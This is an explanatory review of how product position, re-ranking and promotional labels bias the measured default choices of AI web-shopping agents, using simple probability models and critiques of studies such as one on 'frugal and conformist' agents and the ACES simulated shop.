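# How page position, ranking and labels distort the measured default choices of AI shopping agents

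## What an agent's default choice is, and how shuffling the page isolates it

A web-shopping agent is a language model that searches a shop's pages or product data and chooses or buys an item for a user. Several companies now offer such agents to the public. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can pay with a card that the user has authorised, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*, though DoorDash and Uber have so far reported relatively few orders from agents. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which only 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. But users who review a purchase do so after the agent has already narrowed the whole shop down to one item or a short list.

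Users often give shopping agents loose requests. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026) describes agents that build a shortlist from a budget and a few facts about the recipient. The request "buy headphones" gives an agent even less information. It is a vague instruction, which names the kind of product but not the price, brand, quality or values the user cares about. To learn how an agent chooses without those details, researchers give it a vague instruction, let it shop on a mock site and record what it picks. The agent's measured default is what it chooses under a vague instruction in a given experiment.

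An agent's measured default choice may reflect the page layout as well as the model's preferences. If an agent keeps buying the cheap headphones, it may prefer cheap headphones, or it may be responding to their position at the top of the page or a badge on them. The same agent might have bought something else if the page had been arranged differently.

### What the agent sees of the shop

Most web agents have the same basic design. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a core language model, a memory for intermediate notes, and tools that click, type and scroll. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the new state of the page and plans again. The model receives the page in one of three forms, and "first on the page" means something slightly different in each.

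A screenshot agent receives a picture of the browser window, including the product photos and the visual layout. A product's position therefore has two dimensions, its row and its column. The agent can't see anything below the bottom edge of the window until it scrolls.

Other agents read the page's code. This can be the HTML, the tree of elements that the browser builds from it (the DOM), or the accessibility tree, a compact list of buttons, links, headings and form fields with their labels. For these agents, position means order in the text. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent that reads code may consider an element far down the page at once, if the text version of the page includes it, while a screenshot agent has to scroll first. Some agents get both the code and a screenshot. *WebMall* (2025), a benchmark with several simulated shops, lets researchers supply the accessibility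 tree, the screenshot or both.

In the third form, the agent receives a structured list of ranked products, with names, prices and ratings, through a software interface instead of a web page. A product's position in this list is its rank, since there are no rows or columns. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents that clicked through ordinary shop pages with agents that called such interfaces directly, including interfaces that used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for exposing a service's functions to language models.

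None of the three gets rid of order. Even the simplest product list has a top entry, so an experimenter has no neutral page on which to measure the agent's preferences. The experimenter can only keep the order fixed or vary it.

### How vague is vague

The wording of the request differs between experiments, and this matters a little. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used bare commands such as "Buy headphones" and "Buy milk". In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told the agent that it was helping someone find a good product of a given kind and added, "They haven't specified particular requirements, so use your best judgment". They also asked for something that would suit a typical person. Strictly, an agent that follows this prompt reports a guess about typical buyers. The same model might choose quite differently when the prompt doesn't mention them, so a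 measured default depends on the wording as well as the model.

For now, an agent's default seems to affect a fair amount of what it chooses, even when it can ask the user questions. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five models, including gpt-5.2 and claude-sonnet-4.6, on finding items in a catalogue. All five did well when they had the user's full preferences from the start, but when the request was underspecified, none got back to that level through conversation.

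### Three meanings of "prior"

Researchers often attribute the measured default to the model's "prior", but they use the word for different things. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that agents' behaviour is "shaped by both model priors and environmental cues", which treats the prior as separate from the page's influence. Allouah and colleagues call everything their agent does under the generic prompt "baseline (model-prior) behavior", including its reactions to the page. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on multiple-choice tests, uses "prior" for a model's lean towards an answer slot regardless of the answers' content. The equivalent in shopping would be the part of the default that has nothing to do with the products.

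Here the model prior is any disposition the model has from its training. It has at least two parts. A product preference is a tendency to choose certain products or attributes, such as low prices or high ratings, that persists when the experimenter shuffles positions and labels. A position habit is a tendency to choose a certain place on the page or in the list, whatever product is there. Environmental cues are features of the page other than the product's own attributes, namely the product's slot, its rank or a label. A label is a badge, tag or short sentence attached to a listing, like "Sponsored" or "best seller".

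The division between prior and environment is not clean. The page sets an option's position, but a slot can only sway an agent that has a habit of favouring it, and that habit comes from the model. In *SCOPE* (2025), a study of four-option multiple-choice questions, the ChatGPT and LLaMA models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to take the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. The slots can't explain this difference, because they were the same for every model.

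*When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested whether the habit comes from how the experimenter asks, using a Qwen model that chose among images. Without any habit, the model would have picked the first image in 27.8% of calls. It picked it in 44.8% when the researchers changed the required output from a full ranking to a single choice, and in 51.8% when they replaced the letters A to D with arbitrary codes. They conclude that the preference comes from the model, not the interface. The test covers one model on one kind of task, but together with the differences between models, it is fairly good evidence for that conclusion.

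An experiment can't usefully ask, then, how much of a choice is prior and how much is page. It can ask how much is product preference and how much is position habit, both of which the model carries with it. (Whether a habit of taking the top item is foolish is a separate matter, since on some pages the rank carries information.)

### Order effects before the shopping experiments

Researchers knew well before 2025 that language models were sensitive to the order of options. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, although the prompt told the judge not to let order affect it. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*,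 Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reordered the answers in five benchmarks, using their knowledge of the right answers to find the best and worst scores that GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT could get. The gaps between those scores ranged from roughly 13 to 75 percentage points. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) reports a test that kept the right answer in slot D and swapped only the two wrong options in A and B. The swap changed models' answers, more so for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models and traced much of the effect to the option letters, since some models favour the letter "A" wherever it appears. When they removed the letters, gpt-3.5-turbo's imbalance between slots on a standard exam set fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on their measure, though several other models still had a pronounced imbalance.

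The 2026 evidence on position habits is mixed. In *PerSo* (2026), where models chose between two persuaders in random order, 12 of 15 models took the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, which is close to even. Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. Other evaluations still find extreme cases, mostly with older models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports first-choice rates from 10.9% to 92.3% across 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. A researcher therefore can't assume either way whether a new agent has a strong position habit.

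### Two products, two orders

Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones, A and B, and a user tells an agent to "buy headphones". Let L, the position habit, be the probability that the agent takes whichever pair is listed first. Otherwise, it compares the products and picks A with probability p, the product preference.

If A stands first, the agent can arrive at A by habit or by comparison:

share of A when first = L + (1 − L)p

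If A stands second, habit leads to B and only the comparison can lead to A:

share of A when second = (1 − L)p

If L = 0.4 and p = 0.7, then when A is first, its selection share (the fraction of trials in which the agent chooses it) is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. When A is second, its share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Suppose two research groups test the same agent, each using one page with a fixed layout. One group lists A first, finds that the agent chooses A 82% of the time, and reports a strong preference for A. The other lists B first, finds that the agent chooses B 58% of the time, and reports a modest preference for B. Both groups counted correctly, and the agent's underlying preferences were the same in both tests.

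The remedy is to run both orders equally often, which is called counterbalancing. Subtracting the second share from the first cancels the term with p and leaves L = 0.82 − 0.42 = 0.40.

It is tempting to think that the average of the two shares gives the other thing. The average is 62%, and p is 70%. A bit of algebra shows where the missing eight points went:

average share − 1/2 = (1 − L)(p − 1/2)

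The average falls on the correct side of one half, so we can use counterbalancing to identify which product the agent prefers. But counterbalancing also multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − L, which here reduces it from 20 points to 12. An agent with a strong position habit will therefore look nearly indifferent between products even if it strongly prefers one.

In this example we can undo the shrinkage by dividing 0.42 by 0.6, which gives 0.7. This assumes that on each occasion the agent entirely ignores either the products or the slots. But the first slot may instead work like a bonus, making any product there look somewhat better when the agent compares everything at once. Zheng and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the chance of an answer is proportional to a weight for its slot times a weight for its content. The slot then multiplies A's odds by some factor when A is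 first and divides them by the same factor when A is second, so taking the geometric mean of the two odds cancels its effect. The odds are 0.82/0.18, or 4.56, when A is first and 0.42/0.58, or 0.72, when A is second. Their geometric mean is 1.82, which corresponds to a preference for A of about 64%.

Both accounts reproduce the 82% and the 42% exactly, but p, the agent's preference for A, is 70% under one and 64% under the other. More runs on the same two pages won't show which is right. Estimating p requires a model of how the agent chooses, and the evidence for that model has to come from other data, such as how the shares change when prices change. The large shopping experiments mostly use the conditional logit, a statistical model that turns the features of each option into the probability that the agent chooses it from the set. This model assumes the bonus account.

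The average share still measures how often A sells when the shop puts A first half of the time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) note in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that the shares they estimate from balanced orders describe behaviour under that balance, "not a position-free preference".

### Why 50% can mean two opposite things

The shrinkage is most extreme when L is 1 and the agent always takes the first item. A's share is then 100% when A is listed first and 0% when it is listed second, which averages to 50%. An agent with no position habit that is indifferent between A and B also averages 50%, because it chooses A half the time in either order.

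| Agent | A first | A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit 0.4, prefers A at 0.7 | 82% | 42% | 62% |
| No habit, prefers A at 0.62 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| No habit, indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the first item | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Habit 0.94, always picks A when it compares | 100% | 6% | 53% |

Readers need the columns by order to tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth, because the last column doesn't distinguish them. A counterbalanced experiment has already collected the data for those columns, so researchers only have to report the share for each slot as well as the pooled share.

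The last row is realistic. Under balanced orders, an agent with habit L takes the first item in (1 + L)/2 of all trials. Buecheler and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B took the first of two products in about 97% of trials, an L of about 0.94. Even if this model always preferred one product when it compared the two, its balanced average for that product could not rise above 53%. Buecheler and colleagues left the model out of their comparisons between models. GPT-4o took the first product in 56.3% of trials, an L of about 0.13, so its position habit pulls its averages toward 50% much less. The same ambiguity occurs outside shopping. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a selector that always took the first text would score exactly 0.5 in every comparison, whoever had written the texts.

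### The habit is not a constant

The two-product example treats L as a fixed property of the agent, but results from Wang and colleagues show that it can vary with the options being compared. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answers with ChatGPT's, Vicuna won 51.3% of the time in first position and 23.8% in second. By the formula above, L is about 0.28. When GPT-4 used the same format to compare Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker chatbot, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in both positions, so L was zero. Across their examples, order affected GPT-4's verdicts mainly when it gave the two answers similar scores.

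Pezeshkpour and Hruschka similarly conjectured that order matters on exam questions when the model is uncertain between its top two or three answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reaches much the same result with a formal choice model that has a separate term for position. The paper reports that this term is an average, and that the bias is concentrated in menus where the two options are close in utility. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first option in 56% of trials overall and in about 65% of trials where the sales text gave it little basis for choosing.

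In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changes of position moved Gemini-3-pro's accuracy by only one or two percentage points, while claims of popularity such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered the tested models' scores by 18.5 to 24.5 points in the shopping task. The position effect may be small because the test has correct answers, and a habit of favoring certain positions has little influence when one option is plainly right. An agent told to "buy headphones" and shown eight decent pairs has no stated criterion and several near-equivalent products, which is where we would expect position to matter most. A small order effect on a test with correct answers is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ignore order when it shops by default.

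The subtraction that gave us L measures only the net effect of position. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna and ChatGPT, swapping the order changed the win rate by 27.5 points, or 22 questions out of 80, but the verdict changed on 37 of the 80 because some verdicts moved the other way or involved ties. Similarly, an agent that favours the first slot for some products and the last for others could show no position effect on average.

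### From two products to eight

Shops show more than two items at a time. Eight products can be arranged in 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 orders, which is too many to test for every product category. There are two standard ways to avoid testing every order.

One method is layout randomization, which randomly assigns products to slots in every trial. Allouah and colleagues use it in ACES, their simulated shop with a grid of eight products, and generate 500 random scenarios for each category. Every product is equally likely to get a good slot, so position gives none a systematic advantage.

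The other is a Latin square, a set of eight orders in which every product occupies every slot exactly once. The simplest version starts with any order and repeatedly moves the first product to the end. Zheng and colleagues used this cyclic scheme for multiple-choice answers because it cuts the number of runs for n options from n! to n. It balances which slot each product occupies, but not which products are next to each other. B comes immediately after A in seven of the eight orders, so if A makes whatever follows it look good, B benefits nearly every time. With random orders, B follows A one time in eight. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other squares, so neighbours don't seem to have mattered much, at least for exam questions.

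Suppose again that the agent takes the first item with probability 0.4 and otherwise compares the products, and that a page of eight includes one so poor that the agent never chooses it on a comparison. If the page is fixed and this product is at the top, it gets 40% of all purchases and may well be the best-selling item. If the page is shuffled, its share falls to 0.4/8, or 5%, which is still above the zero it would get from comparison alone. Shuffling pulls every product towards the even share of 12.5%, and an agent that always takes the first item gives each product exactly that share, as an indifferent agent would.

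Researchers can tell these last two agents apart by counting choices from the same trials twice, once by product to measure preferences and once by slot to measure the position habit. The slot count can also reveal habits that a test for "takes the first item" would miss, such as favouring the top row or one of the middle columns of a grid.

*CCD-Bench* (2025), a study of how models settle cultural conflicts, illustrates both counts. It placed ten options by a near-perfect Latin square and collected 36,977 choices from 17 models. In the groups where the lean was strongest, answers in the first slot got about 15.5% of the choices, compared with the 10% expected from an even split. *CCD-Bench* concludes that the remaining effect is too small to threaten its findings, which seems right for the comparison between options. The models still preferred the first slot, but the square spread that preference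 evenly over the ten options so that none of them gained an advantage.

### Labels need their own shuffle

Labels raise the same difficulty because they are correlated with rank on live pages. Allouah and colleagues note that sellers buy sponsored ads to get prominent placement, such as the front page or the top row. A "best seller" badge tends to appear near the top of any list sorted by sales. Researchers who collect an agent's choices from such pages can't tell whether the label or the position caused them.

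Mixing up the effects of position and a label can even make a label that puts the agent off seem to attract it. Suppose two products are equally good, but one has a "Sponsored" tag that lowers its share from 50% to 40% when the agent compares them. Suppose again that the agent picks the first product out of habit 40% of the time and compares the two otherwise. If the sponsored product always stands first, its share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, and the agent appears to like advertising. If it stands second half of the time, it gets 24% in that position and 44% on average, which is below 50% and shows that the tag puts the agent off.

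An experimenter therefore has to assign labels independently of slots. Shuffling the products isn't enough if the label always stays at the top of the page. Moving one labelled product around isn't enough either, because the agent may simply prefer that product. Buecheler and colleagues handle both problems with a two-product design in which either product can carry the label and the labelled product can stand first or second, which makes four states. They ran 24 trials in each cell of their experiment, six per state. With eight products, a single label already has 64 combinations of product and slot, so random assignment becomes the practical choice. ACES randomizes both the order of the products and which of them carry a label.

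A ranking can act as a label. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents chose songs, and in some conditions could see how many other agents had recommended each one. When the titles were shuffled separately for each agent, a preference for early positions favored different songs for different agents, so it couldn't give any one song an overall advantage. When the list was sorted by popularity, an agent that chose the top song might have been following the crowd or just favoring the top position. Separating these two effects required estimating the position preference from the shuffled condition and assuming that it still held on the sorted list.

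### How many runs

Shuffling the page removes position bias, but the measured share still varies by chance. If an agent chooses a product with true probability s and a researcher runs n independent trials, the standard error of the measured share is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. When s is one half, this is about 6.7 percentage points for 55 trials and about 2.2 points for 500.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues had 55 usable runs without any stated values or preferences, and Allouah and colleagues had 500 scenarios per category. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the margin on a share is 13 points for 55 runs and a little over four for 500. For the agent in the two-product example, whose balanced average was 62%, the interval after 55 runs would typically be about 49% to 75%. Because that range includes 50%, it leaves open whether the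 agent prefers A at all. After 500 runs the interval would be about 58% to 66%.

The position habit is harder to measure than the share because it is a difference between two halves of the data. When the share is near one half, the standard error of that difference is about 13 points with 55 runs split between two orders, and about 4.5 points with 500. A grid of eight products leaves even less data for each position. Each product appears in each slot about 62 times in 500 random orders, and about seven times in 55.

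With so few runs, exact counterbalancing works better than random shuffling. If an agent always takes the first item, A's measured share is the share of trials that list A first. In 55 random orders, chance will typically move that share 6.7 points away from 50%. If the researcher instead puts A first in exactly half of an even number of trials, the share is exactly 50% every time. The gain is smaller for an agent that favors the first item less strongly.

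These formulas also assume that the runs are independent draws from the situation being studied, which is usually not quite true. Buecheler and colleagues collected 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and they warn that their intervals may understate the uncertainty about other products. Repeating trials with the same pairs makes the estimates for those pairs more precise but provides little information about other products.

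This is even more true of a page that never changes. Five hundred runs with A always in first place would give A a share of 82%, with a standard error of only 1.7 points. Adding more runs would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would stay 12 points away from the agent's preference between the two products.

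## A study with fixed labels: web agents that appeared frugal and conformist

Gebreegziabher and colleagues, from Notre Dame and IBM, ran their agents on pages where the labels stayed on the same items and a stored ranking set the order of the list. In their study, which appeared at the 2026 conference on intelligent user interfaces (IUI), they conclude that web agents have values of their own and are not neutral optimizers. When users don't mention any values, the agents seem to default to frugality and conformity.

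The study's main question is whether telling an agent about a user's values changes what it does. Fixed pages suit this question because agents with different prompts see the same shop. But with fixed pages, researchers can't tell whether an agent's default choices reflect its product preferences or a habit of picking items in certain positions.

### Six replica sites and a user called Sarah

The researchers built copies of six kinds of website and wrote 14 short tasks for them. On RiverBuy, a copy of Amazon, the agents had to buy milk, headphones or shoes. On the other sites, they booked two flights from Chicago, picked a coffee shop and a restaurant, rented three cars, reserved two hotels and chose two homes to buy.

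Three of the four agents used Browser-use, an open-source library that lets a language model operate a browser. Their models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The fourth agent was OpenAI's Operator. Every run started in a fresh browser session, and the agents wrote out their reasoning before each action.

In most runs, the prompt introduced Sarah, a 30-year-old who values one particular thing, and defined that thing. It was one of six abstract values (universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation) or six concrete preferences (cost savings, vegan products, luxury, health, self-service and local businesses). The baseline prompt gave only the task. The researchers dropped the runs that never reached a final page, which left 427. The prompt named a value in 220 of these, a preference in 152 and neither in 55.

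Telling the agent about Sarah did change its behaviour. The researchers broke each run into pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter, and measured how far two runs overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.17 between runs with the same value or preference and 0.08 between runs with different ones. Both figures are low, but the difference is statistically clear. Agents tended to follow preference prompts literally, as when GPT-4o searched for "discount headphones". Value prompts led to more interpretation, but agents sometimes did not act on it. When the value was tradition, some agents said they would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, then filtered for more than four stars and took the first result.

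### What the agents bought without guidance

The researchers measured frugality in the baseline runs by each purchase's price percentile among the available options. The mean was about 28 for milk, 42 for shoes and 9 for headphones. All the milk came from the cheapest 40% of options and all the headphones from the cheapest quarter. The shoes cost $44.26 on average, against $50.09 for all suitable pairs. The agents' written reasoning often mentioned affordability or a discount. When price cues were missing or unclear, the agents tended to justify their choices by product ratings, and they also treated best-seller badges as a reason to settle on a product.

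Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpreted the agents' attention to price as frugality and their attention to ratings and badges as conformity. They also found that agents took fewer steps in the baseline than with guidance, and described a general bias towards finishing quickly.

Fifty-five runs over 14 tasks come to about four per task, or roughly one for each agent, so the price figures rest on about a dozen purchases. Those purchases are stronger evidence if the agents chose independently. If four agents each picked headphones at random, all four picks would be in the cheapest quarter only (1/4)⁴ of the time, or 0.4%. But if all four took the top item from the same list, and its position was unrelated to price, all four picks would be in the cheapest quarter 25% of the time.

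The summary figures fit the second possibility fairly well. For headphones, the mean and the median are both 9.38, which would happen if every agent had bought the same pair, though a symmetrical spread would also produce this result. For shoes, half the purchases fell in the cheapest quarter and the other half at or above the 40th percentile, so the agents were probably not all taking the same top item. Shoes are also the category where the agents looked least frugal.

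### The model that ordered the list

The order of the list also depended partly on price. In many recommender systems, a fast retriever collects candidates and a slower model, the re-ranker, puts them in order. On the replica sites, the re-ranker was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt included instructions to score each item from 0 to 100 for how well it satisfied the query and to consider price, value and quality signals, among other things. The testbed then cached the result.

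So one language model had already ordered the products, taking price and quality into account, before another chose among them. Suppose gpt-4o-mini, the re-ranker, puts a cheap, well-rated pair of headphones first. An agent that ignores price and ratings and always takes the top item will buy that pair every time, and its purchases will look both frugal and conformist. If the re-ranker had put an expensive brand first, the same agent would have appeared to prefer luxury.

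The paper describes the generic or default outcome as "usually the first option on screen" when explaining that value prompts moved agents away from that option. A baseline in which agents usually take the first option is poor evidence of their product preferences.

A re-ranker can also have its own position bias. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families rank lists of 25 films or books, each in 20 random orders. They took the rankings from the models' probabilities instead of sampled text, so only the input order could change the result. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and dataset.

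With tau written as τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders is

share of pairs reversed = (1 − τ)/2

which here gives 15% to 21%. In other words, when the models received the same 25 items in a different order, they changed their minds about roughly one pair in six. The habit need not favour early items. With Llama-3.2-3B on the film lists, items late in the input were more likely to reach the top five, so a shopper could find at the top of the page something that the retriever had put near the bottom.

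Caching fixed one of these rankings for each search, so every agent that typed the same search saw the same item on top, although a different input order might have put another one there. Bito and colleagues tested other models and a different prompt, so their results don't measure how unstable gpt-4o-mini's rankings were.

An experimenter who wants a random order has to shuffle the list after the re-ranker runs. In Bito and colleagues' results, when the shuffle came first, around four-fifths of the pairs still came out in the same order, compared with half for truly random lists. The re-ranker undoes most of the randomization, and the experimenter may not notice. Evening out the average effect of input position doesn't make the rankings stable. One correction method in the same study gave items a fairly equal chance of reaching the top five from any input slot, yet its rankings of the same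 list hardly agreed, with tau below 0.13.

Factors other than relevance and input order can also move an item up. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) notes that language-model re-rankers are often sensitive to how frequently an item occurs in their training data. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that brand preferences gave some products near-total dominance in language models' recommendations when the products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared once the products differed at all in quality. A search for "headphones" returns many similar products, and a re-ranker might well order them by brand.

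### Were the agents buying cheapness?

The slot and the re-ranker's preferences could therefore both still explain the cheap purchases. The label could too, at least for headphones, because that page had discount badges. If a cheap pair had the badge, agents may have chosen it for the badge rather than the price.

The agents' written reasoning is some evidence against all three, since an agent that writes "this seems affordable" has at least read the price. But the study also documents agents that name one consideration and act on another, so the logs aren't enough to determine which feature decided the purchase.

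Better evidence comes from experiments that control position. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three New York hotels, repeated each choice with the options swapped, and asked only which option the model would choose. Five small open models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. Of the other 23, 21 tended to avoid higher prices when the analysis accounted separately for price, quality and position. Allouah and colleagues likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were less likely to choose higher-priced products when positions were random, though the size of the effect differed greatly between models.

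These results make it unlikely that the slot alone explains the agents' choices. The models that ignored the hotels' attributes were small, and GPT-4o, which ran one of the four agents here, showed only a weak position bias in the tests by Buecheler and colleagues. The agents on RiverBuy may well have preferred cheaper milk, other things being equal.

But a dislike of higher prices is weak evidence of frugality, since almost any buyer would rather pay less for the same thing. A frugal buyer gives up more quality to save money, and the models differ enormously in how much they give up. Kireyev estimated how much each model would pay per night for one extra point of review score, and the estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071 among the 20 models with reliable ones. On identical two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A default that varies this much between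 models is hard to describe as a value of web agents in general.

The prompt may also have contributed to the apparent frugality, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues required their agents to reason in writing. When Kireyev had models reason in writing before answering, all five that did so gave more weight to price, and the value Phi-4 Mini placed on a review point fell from $1,020 to $147.

The screenshots in the study's logs may be enough to check whether the agents were choosing by price or by position. They could be used to record the position of each purchase and the price percentile of the first product listed. If the first headphones listed were at the ninth price percentile and every agent bought them, the baseline would be weak evidence that price mattered. If agents skipped more expensive items to buy a cheap one further down, the evidence for frugality would be much stronger.

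### Were they following the crowd?

The evidence for conformity is weaker. It comes from the agents' reasoning, and the paper has a table of percentiles for prices but not for ratings. The re-ranker's prompt mentioned quality signals, so the re-ranker may have placed highly rated items near the top. The best-seller badges stayed on particular items, so an agent that bought one of those items might have chosen it for the badge, the product itself or its position on the page.

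Again, position-controlled experiments support part of the finding. Allouah and colleagues found that higher ratings and more reviews made an agent more likely to choose a product wherever it appeared on the page. A best-seller badge is a different cue, though, so these results don't by themselves support a claim about badges.

The study defines conformity as restraining disruptive impulses and adhering to social norms. A preference for high ratings, even if confirmed, would not be enough to show this, because a shopper who knows nothing about headphones and picks the pair with 4.7 stars may just be using the best evidence of quality on the page. To distinguish conformity from the use of such evidence, an experimenter would need cases where popularity and quality diverge, such as a best seller with mediocre ratings.

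### The discounted headphones

When told in the prompt that Sarah valued frugality, agents buying headphones consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, although comparable pairs without a badge cost less. One agent justified buying a pair reduced from $107.99 to $89.99 as good value for money.

An agent looking for the lowest price wouldn't have done this, so price preference can't be the whole explanation. The choice also counts against the simple explanation that a re-ranker moves cheap items to the top and agents take them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat it as a case of the interface overriding the stated value, and the badge is the obvious candidate. But "the first discounted item" describes both a label and a position, and on a fixed page it also identifies a single product, so only shuffling could separate the effects of label, position and product.

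A more charitable reading is also possible, because the study counted either a lower price or a discount as frugal in shopping tasks. An agent that takes frugality to mean finding a bargain is still responding to what Sarah wants, though it has arguably misjudged it.

This result does not fit easily with the baseline. Without guidance, agents bought headphones at about the ninth percentile of price, so few pairs were cheaper. If the discounted pair was more expensive than that, asking for frugality made agents spend more, which is odd if they are frugal by default. If it was the same pair, the unguided agents were also buying a discounted item, and the discount badge may explain their apparent frugality.

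### Fewer steps on the pages with labels

The study's largest effects were on how long agents searched. The table gives the mean number of steps in tasks with and without promotional labels.

| Agent | Value named: no labels | Value named: labels | Preference named: no labels | Preference named: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
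| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 3.50 |

Three of the agents took 40% to 56% fewer steps. The drop for Operator was smaller and not statistically significant. Gebreegziabher and colleagues infer that agents stop looking once a discount or badge gives them a reason to commit.

However, the labels appeared on only six of the 14 tasks, so comparing pages with and without labels also means comparing different tasks. According to the paper, some tasks were shorter than others anyway, with RiverBuy purchases taking fewer steps and car rentals more. In a regression across all the agents that controlled for the model and the type of task, the labels still predicted fewer steps.

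Whether this control can work depends on what a type of task is. In outline the regression is

steps = a + b × labels + model term + task term

where b is the effect of the labels. If each of the 14 tasks has its own term, b has no unique value. One could add two steps to b, subtract two from the terms of the six labelled tasks, and every prediction would stay the same. If the terms stand for broader types such as shopping or travel, the regression can produce a figure for b, but it does so by comparing, say, headphones with labels to milk without them. Any other reason why one errand is shorter than the other ends up in b.

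The significance tests don't solve this problem. The means, standard deviations and t-values for the value runs imply groups of about five to seven observations, although each agent had around 55 such runs. That would make sense if the tests compared averages for whole tasks. The effect is large and appears in several agents, so it may well be real, but showing that requires running the same task with and without the labels. We also can't tell from a shorter search which item the agent bought.

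The link between searching longer and respecting the user's values has the same weakness. Runs that matched the stated value took 1.77 more steps on average than runs that contradicted it. Short tasks that offered few ways to act on a value could produce this pattern even if longer deliberation had no benefit. The association is also weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives an effect size (the share of variance explained) of 0.13, but its F-statistic of 6.53, with 2 and 424 degrees of freedom, implies about 0.03.

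### What the authors concede, and the case in their favour

Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They relied mainly on one tool, a small selection of sites and a fixed set of promotional cues, while live sites have shifting layouts and timed deals. They used one simple style of prompt and gave Sarah a single value at a time. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may differ from what drove its choice. They don't list the order of the products or the re-ranker as limits.

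The best argument for their conclusion is that they claim only that the model and the page both play a part, which is less than the words "frugality" and "conformity" suggest. An agent that picks the top item, or the one with a badge, is no more a neutral optimizer than one that prefers low prices. Each rival explanation of the baseline purchases therefore still implies that the agent wasn't neutral, unless the re-ranker accounts for them entirely. The comparisons between prompts are also sounder than the baseline, because the sites and labels stayed the same while the stated value changed, although agents that typed different searches could still get different lists. Together with the price and rating effects in the position-controlled experiments, this makes a good case that agents bring dispositions to the page that the user hasn't asked for.

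Calling one of those dispositions frugality requires a standard of ordinary spending, and the only available comparison suggests that the models pay more for quality than people do. Kireyev collected published estimates of what people pay for one more review point on a $250 hotel room, which range from nothing to about $61. Among the 20 models, the lowest figure was $68 and the median was $269. However, the human studies measured somewhat different things, and nobody has yet given people the same hotel choices.

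## ACES: shuffled positions in an eight-product grid

Gebreegziabher and colleagues could not separate an agent's preference for cheap items from a preference for items at the top of the page, because their pages never changed. ACES, a simulated shop that Allouah and colleagues first described in August 2025, randomly changes almost everything on the page between trials. The figures in this section come from the October 2025 version of their paper, which focuses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their later poster, which uses Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, still reports position effects that differ between models.

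### One screenshot, eight products

The agent opens the shop, searches for a product, receives one screenshot of the results and adds an item to the cart. The results are eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The screenshot shows the whole grid, so the agent doesn't need to scroll to see the bottom row. Along with the vague request, the prompt asks the agent to compare the products in writing before it decides. The eight product categories are toothpaste, toilet paper, staplers, mousepads, phone covers, office lamps, fitness watches and washing machines.

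For each category, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page. In each one, chance determines:

- the slot of every product
- which one to four listings have a "Sponsored" tag, which other listing has an "Overall Pick" tag, and which of the rest has a warning that only a few are left
- the price, which stays between 74% and 135% of the original about two-thirds of the time
- the rating, which for a 4.5-star product can fall anywhere from 4.1 to 4.9
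- the number of reviews, which varies more widely, often doubling or halving

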